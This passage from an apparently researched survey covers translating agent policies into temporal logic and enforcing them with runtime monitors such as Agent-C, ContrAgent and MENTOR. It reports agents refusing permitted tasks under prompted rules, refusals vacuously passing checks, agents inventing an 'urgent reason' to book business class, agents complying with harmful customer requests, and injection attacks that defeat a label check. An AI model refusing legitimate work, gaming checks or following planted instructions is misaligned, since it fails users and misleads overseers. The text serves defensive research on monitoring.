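Neither refund formula links the approval to a particular refund. Once a manager has approved a $10 refund, both formulas allow a $1,000 refund to someone else. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by tracking each rule separately for each object it concerns. In its travel-booking example, checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

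A benchmark can score a translation by its text or by its meaning. Text matching would reject F b ∧ F a if the reference answer is F a ∧ F b, although the two are equivalent. A test of logical equivalence checks whether any trajectory satisfies one formula and violates the other, as the session without a refund does.

A measure's name doesn't always show what it measures. *GinSign* (2025) reports a score called "logical equivalence", but describes it as a check that the operators and placeholders have the correct syntax. Its stricter score also requires each placeholder to stand for the right proposition. Lang2LTL, an earlier system, got 100% on logical equivalence in all three test domains. On the stricter score, it got 74%, 59% and 39%, while the system that *GinSign* introduces got 98%, 93% and 95%.

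*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) scores semantic equivalence on requirements with nested temporal operators. GPT-4o scored 8.3% without examples and 14.7% with five, although 78.2% of its formulas with five examples had correct syntax. Its main error was using propositions that didn't match the ones provided, or inventing new ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of how often the best current models fail. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested whether a formula's meaning matched the requirement, without requiring an exact match with the reference text.

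Some benchmarks start with formulas and generate the English from them. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) turns Gφ into "always φ holds", while the benchmark in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) fills in 43 templates. Each generated sentence has one reference formula, so a high score doesn't show that a system can detect the ambiguity in "before". The second benchmark also supplies example trajectories, which could distinguish between readings of the word if they include cases where those readings differ.

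MENTOR uses test trajectories to check its translations. One language model translates a manual into rules, and a second generates trajectories and labels each as allowed or forbidden. A program compares these labels with the results of applying the rules and returns any disagreements for revision. Anand and colleagues note that agreement is some evidence of a correct translation but not proof. If both models misinterpret "before" in the same way, the program won't detect the error.

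### Blocking forbidden steps

Yang, Raman and colleagues built Safety Chip, an early monitor for robots directed by a language model. It translates each safety instruction into LTL, joins the formulas with "and", and compiles the result into an automaton. The monitor rejects any step proposed by the model that the automaton forbids. A language model then explains the violation, and the agent tries again with the explanation in its prompt. The monitor also rejects an attempt to stop while a requirement is still unmet.

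The team tested it with GPT-4 on simulated household tasks with one to five safety instructions each. The table gives the success rate, then the share of runs without a violation.

| Agent | Moving between rooms | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|
| No safety instructions | 90%, 38% | 94%, 30% |
| Instructions in the prompt | 100%, 56% | 100%, 56% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76%, 84% | 88%, 94% |
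| Safety Chip, formulas checked by experts | 98%, 100% | 98%, 100% |

Translation errors account for the difference between the last two rows. They led to violations and also prevented the agent from finishing tasks. The simulator supplied the locations and states of objects, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of labelling errors.

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, applies the same idea to tool calls. One rule requires a customer-service agent to identify the user before opening an order, and to open only that user's orders. While the model writes a call, a logic solver checks whether adding it to the record would break a rule. If so, Agent-C backs up and has the model write a different call. With commercial models that don't expose their token probabilities, it requests a whole new call instead.

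Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, in which a language model plays the customer. Success in the table requires completing the task without breaking a rule.

| Model and domain | Runs with violations, without → with Agent-C | Success, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 7% → 0% | 77% → 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 30% → 0% | 42% → 44% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 62% → 0% | 26% → 53% |
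| Qwen3-32B, airline | 65% → 0% | 17% → 36% |

In 17 retail scenarios where the customer tried to make the agent break the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds. Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows complies with the formal rules, so the 0% result confirms that the enforcement works, but it doesn't show that the rules capture everything in the written policy.

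In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) present ContrAgent, a monitor that needs less computation. After every call, it rewrites each rule to keep only what the rest of the session must satisfy, as LTL2Action does with its formulas. They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of seven customer-service domains, measuring success as completing permitted tasks and safety as blocking forbidden ones.

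| Method | Success | Safety | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Prompting and the second model both made the agent refuse many permitted tasks. Prompting also depended heavily on the model. Its safety fell from 94% to 45% with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. The benchmark supplied the procedures in a structured form, so this test provides little evidence about translating ordinary policy documents. Two of the three authors have a commercial interest because they belong to Sponsio Labs, whose monitoring software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

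Checking rules one at a time can miss a violation that has become unavoidable. Suppose the agent must send a confirmation after every refund but may not write to a customer whose account is closed. If it issues a refund and then closes the account before sending the confirmation, it has broken neither rule yet, but it can no longer satisfy both. ContrAgent checks each rule separately, so it would allow the closure. MENTOR would block the closure because it combines the rules in one game against the environment, as shields for robots do.

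MENTOR also suggests a useful next step, adapting an idea from the shields in *Follow the STARs*. For example, if the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, the reply quotes the rule and gives the call for checking it. When MENTOR has access to the model's token probabilities, it can also set the probability of forbidden tool names to zero and raise the probability of useful ones, with a larger increase each time the agent puts off a useful call.

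Anand and colleagues measured how often all five attempts at a task succeeded and followed the manual. In four domains, text feedback raised this rate for GPT-5.4 mini from 62% to 77%, 49% to 63%, 21% to 40% and 34% to 61%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose by 3 to 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 sometimes used the text feedback poorly, but changing its token probabilities raised its rate from about 5–20% to about 30–60%. The three rival guards gave less guidance, and agents often repeated the same blocked call. Translating the manuals required a $100-a-month Claude subscription, and the most expensive model for labelling text cost 0.3 to 1.2 cents per task.

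How the system responds to a violation also affects compliance. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compared two responses on seven models. The first blocks a call with a warning but lets it through if the agent repeats it. This improved average compliance for five models, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash rising from 0.60 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second ends the run after three violations of the same rule, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's compliance fell to 0.53. For three models, ending the run gave worse compliance than no enforcement, since a stopped agent can't correct its mistakes or finish the remaining steps.

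### Training on formal checks

The same rules can provide a reward for fine-tuning. AgentLTL gives each rule a weight and scores a finished run by

C = 1 − (weight of the violated rules) / (weight of all rules).

An agent that satisfies some of the rules earns partial credit, but a high score can hide a serious violation. With ten equally weighted rules, an agent that breaks only the rule requiring approval before a refund still scores 0.9.

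Elkoussy and Perez fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, on 300 tasks with simple arithmetic tools. Half of the reward came from C, a quarter from getting the right answer, and a quarter from similarity to a reference sequence of tool calls. On two types of procedure absent from training, average compliance rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and the share of correct answers rose from 8% to 46%. On the full benchmark, the share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The model still failed every task that combined nested loops with branching.

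These gains show that training on the combined reward taught the model something about following procedures, but it's unclear how much the temporal rules contributed because the experiment didn't compare it with a model trained only on answers and reference sequences. The experiment also tested only one model, with tools that always returned clean, predictable results.

A model can also satisfy some rules by doing nothing. In a separate test, Elkoussy and Perez checked whether every name, file path and number in an answer had appeared in a tool's output. More answers passed when models were instructed to answer only from retrieved evidence, but for the larger models most of the additional passes were refusals. A refusal contains nothing to check, so it satisfies the rule vacuously, and training on this rule alone would favour refusing.

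Language models can also write the reward machine for another learner. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses foundation models to generate reward machines, and *RM-VLM* (2026) turns task descriptions into reward machines grounded in vision. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 to write machines for four grid tasks, with five attempts per task for each model. They checked by hand whether each machine gave exactly the rewards in the description. GPT-4o was right in 15 of 20 attempts, and o3 in all 20. All five of GPT-4o's errors were on the most complex task, and each involved a single wrong transition. The prompt listed the available propositions with their meanings, so the models didn't have to recognize anything in the environment.

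### Learning what the propositions mean

The main part of *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* deals with recognizing the propositions. It starts from a fixed set of recorded trajectories with labels for the propositions that are true at each step:

1. **Ground.** A neural network learns to predict from the environment's state which propositions are true.
2. **Compose.** A user writes a new task as a reward machine over the same propositions. The agent runs the machine on its own predicted labels, which gives it rewards without any outside feedback.
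3. **Reinforce.** An ordinary learning algorithm trains a policy that observes both the environment's state and the machine's state.

For tasks with sparse rewards, the method also learns from the recordings how close the agent is to making each proposition true or false. With n propositions this takes 2n value functions. These values combine as robustness does, with the maximum for "or" and the minimum for "and", though here the results are only approximate. If V_φ(s) is the resulting value for the condition φ on a transition from machine state u to u′, the value of the whole task is roughly

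V(s, u) ≈ max V_φ(s) · (r + γv(u′)),

where the maximum is over the transitions out of u, r is the transition's reward and v(u′) is a rough value for the next machine state. The agent gets a small additional reward whenever this estimate rises.

The estimate can be very inaccurate when conditions conflict. On the robot's line, with unit steps and γ = 0.9, the conditions x ≥ 3 and x ≤ −3 are each three steps from x = 0, so each has a value of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The method would also give the combined condition "x ≥ 3 and x ≤ −3" a value of 0.73, although no position satisfies both.

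Li and colleagues tested the method in two environments. For the grid with coloured triangles and circles, they used 5,000 recordings of random movement. For a simulated robot gripper with two drawers and three boxes, they recorded 350 trajectories by steering the gripper themselves. The table compares the best return in the recordings with the average return after training, with and without the additional reward.

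| Task | Best recording | Full method | No additional reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit three triangles in order | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Repeat that tour as often as possible | 3 | 5.36 | 4.68 |
| Visit all six objects in a set colour order | 1 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Visit three colours, avoiding triangles | 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Hold up the red box as long as possible | 736 | 1,538 | 0 |
| Find the green box and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

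The agent also made progress on picking up all three boxes in order, although no recording involved handling more than one box. A baseline network learned to predict the rewards for each whole task from the same recordings. In the gripper environment, the policy trained on these predictions earned high predicted rewards but almost no real ones. This supports the idea that learning the propositions separately and combining them with logic needs less data than learning each task as a whole.

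A hand-written program labelled the recordings in the experiment, which was possible because the simulator tracks whether a drawer is open. Nobody can write such a program for "the user has consented", so the experiment doesn't show how to label propositions like that one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity in the propositions remains a concern.

### Auditable rules and uncertain labels

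The best argument for explicit rules is that people can inspect them. When ContrAgent blocks a call, it identifies the rule and the call, and the same record always gives the same verdict. In recorded runs from τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, Xiao and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 reached the right final outcome in all four attempts on 25–60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but on every one of those tasks it broke a rule in at least one attempt. The breakdown by rule shows that 97–99% of its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. A manager can decide whether that matters, which would be harder with a single safety score from another language model.

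One objection is that the rules are easy to write, and the hard part is judging whether their propositions are true. In Agent-C, for example, some actions need the user's approval, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool called action_confirmed, which the agent calls to record that approval. If the user says "maybe" to a refund and the agent takes it as "yes" and calls the tool, the refund satisfies the formula. The proof of compliance still holds, but it shows only that the agent called action_confirmed, not that the user consented.

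In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark where attackers hide instructions in emails and other text. Their rules required approval before risky actions such as payments and deletions. The runs contained no approvals, so the temporal part of each rule had no effect and the monitor just reported risky types of action. It flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs overall. In the banking tasks, those figures were 97.4% and 79.2%.

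The program labelling the runs got even simple labels wrong because it looked for "ack" as a sign of approval and found it in the names of unrelated Slack tools. Detection rose from 61.6% to 70.1% after Kekatos and colleagues corrected this and another matching error. Attackers can also target the labels. With one planted line of text, a simple check on where data came from missed 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Linking each piece of data to the lookup that produced it stopped this attack without flagging more harmless runs.

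Defenders of explicit rules can reply that a narrow question is easier to answer and test than a broad one. MENTOR's labelling model only picks a label from a short list, such as whether a distance is below 500 km, rather than judging whether the agent is behaving well. Anand and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini and a fine-tuned model with four billion parameters were both good enough for this. Consent is harder to label, but a team can still measure the error rate on real conversations. If the labelling model wrongly reports consent in 2% of conversations where the user hasn't given it, even a perfect monitor would let those conversations through.

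A better solution, where possible, is to have software directly record whether the proposition is true. If the user has to press a confirmation button that the agent can't operate, the log shows whether the user pressed it for this refund. Kekatos and colleagues propose a standard record with twelve fields so that monitors have the history they need. The case for temporal rules is strong for events that software can record this way, such as logins, approvals and payments, but weaker for propositions such as "the traveller has an urgent reason", which MENTOR's example requires for a business-class ticket. Anand and colleagues found that agents without a shield often invented an urgent reason to book business class, and a button wouldn't stop a traveller from inventing one too.
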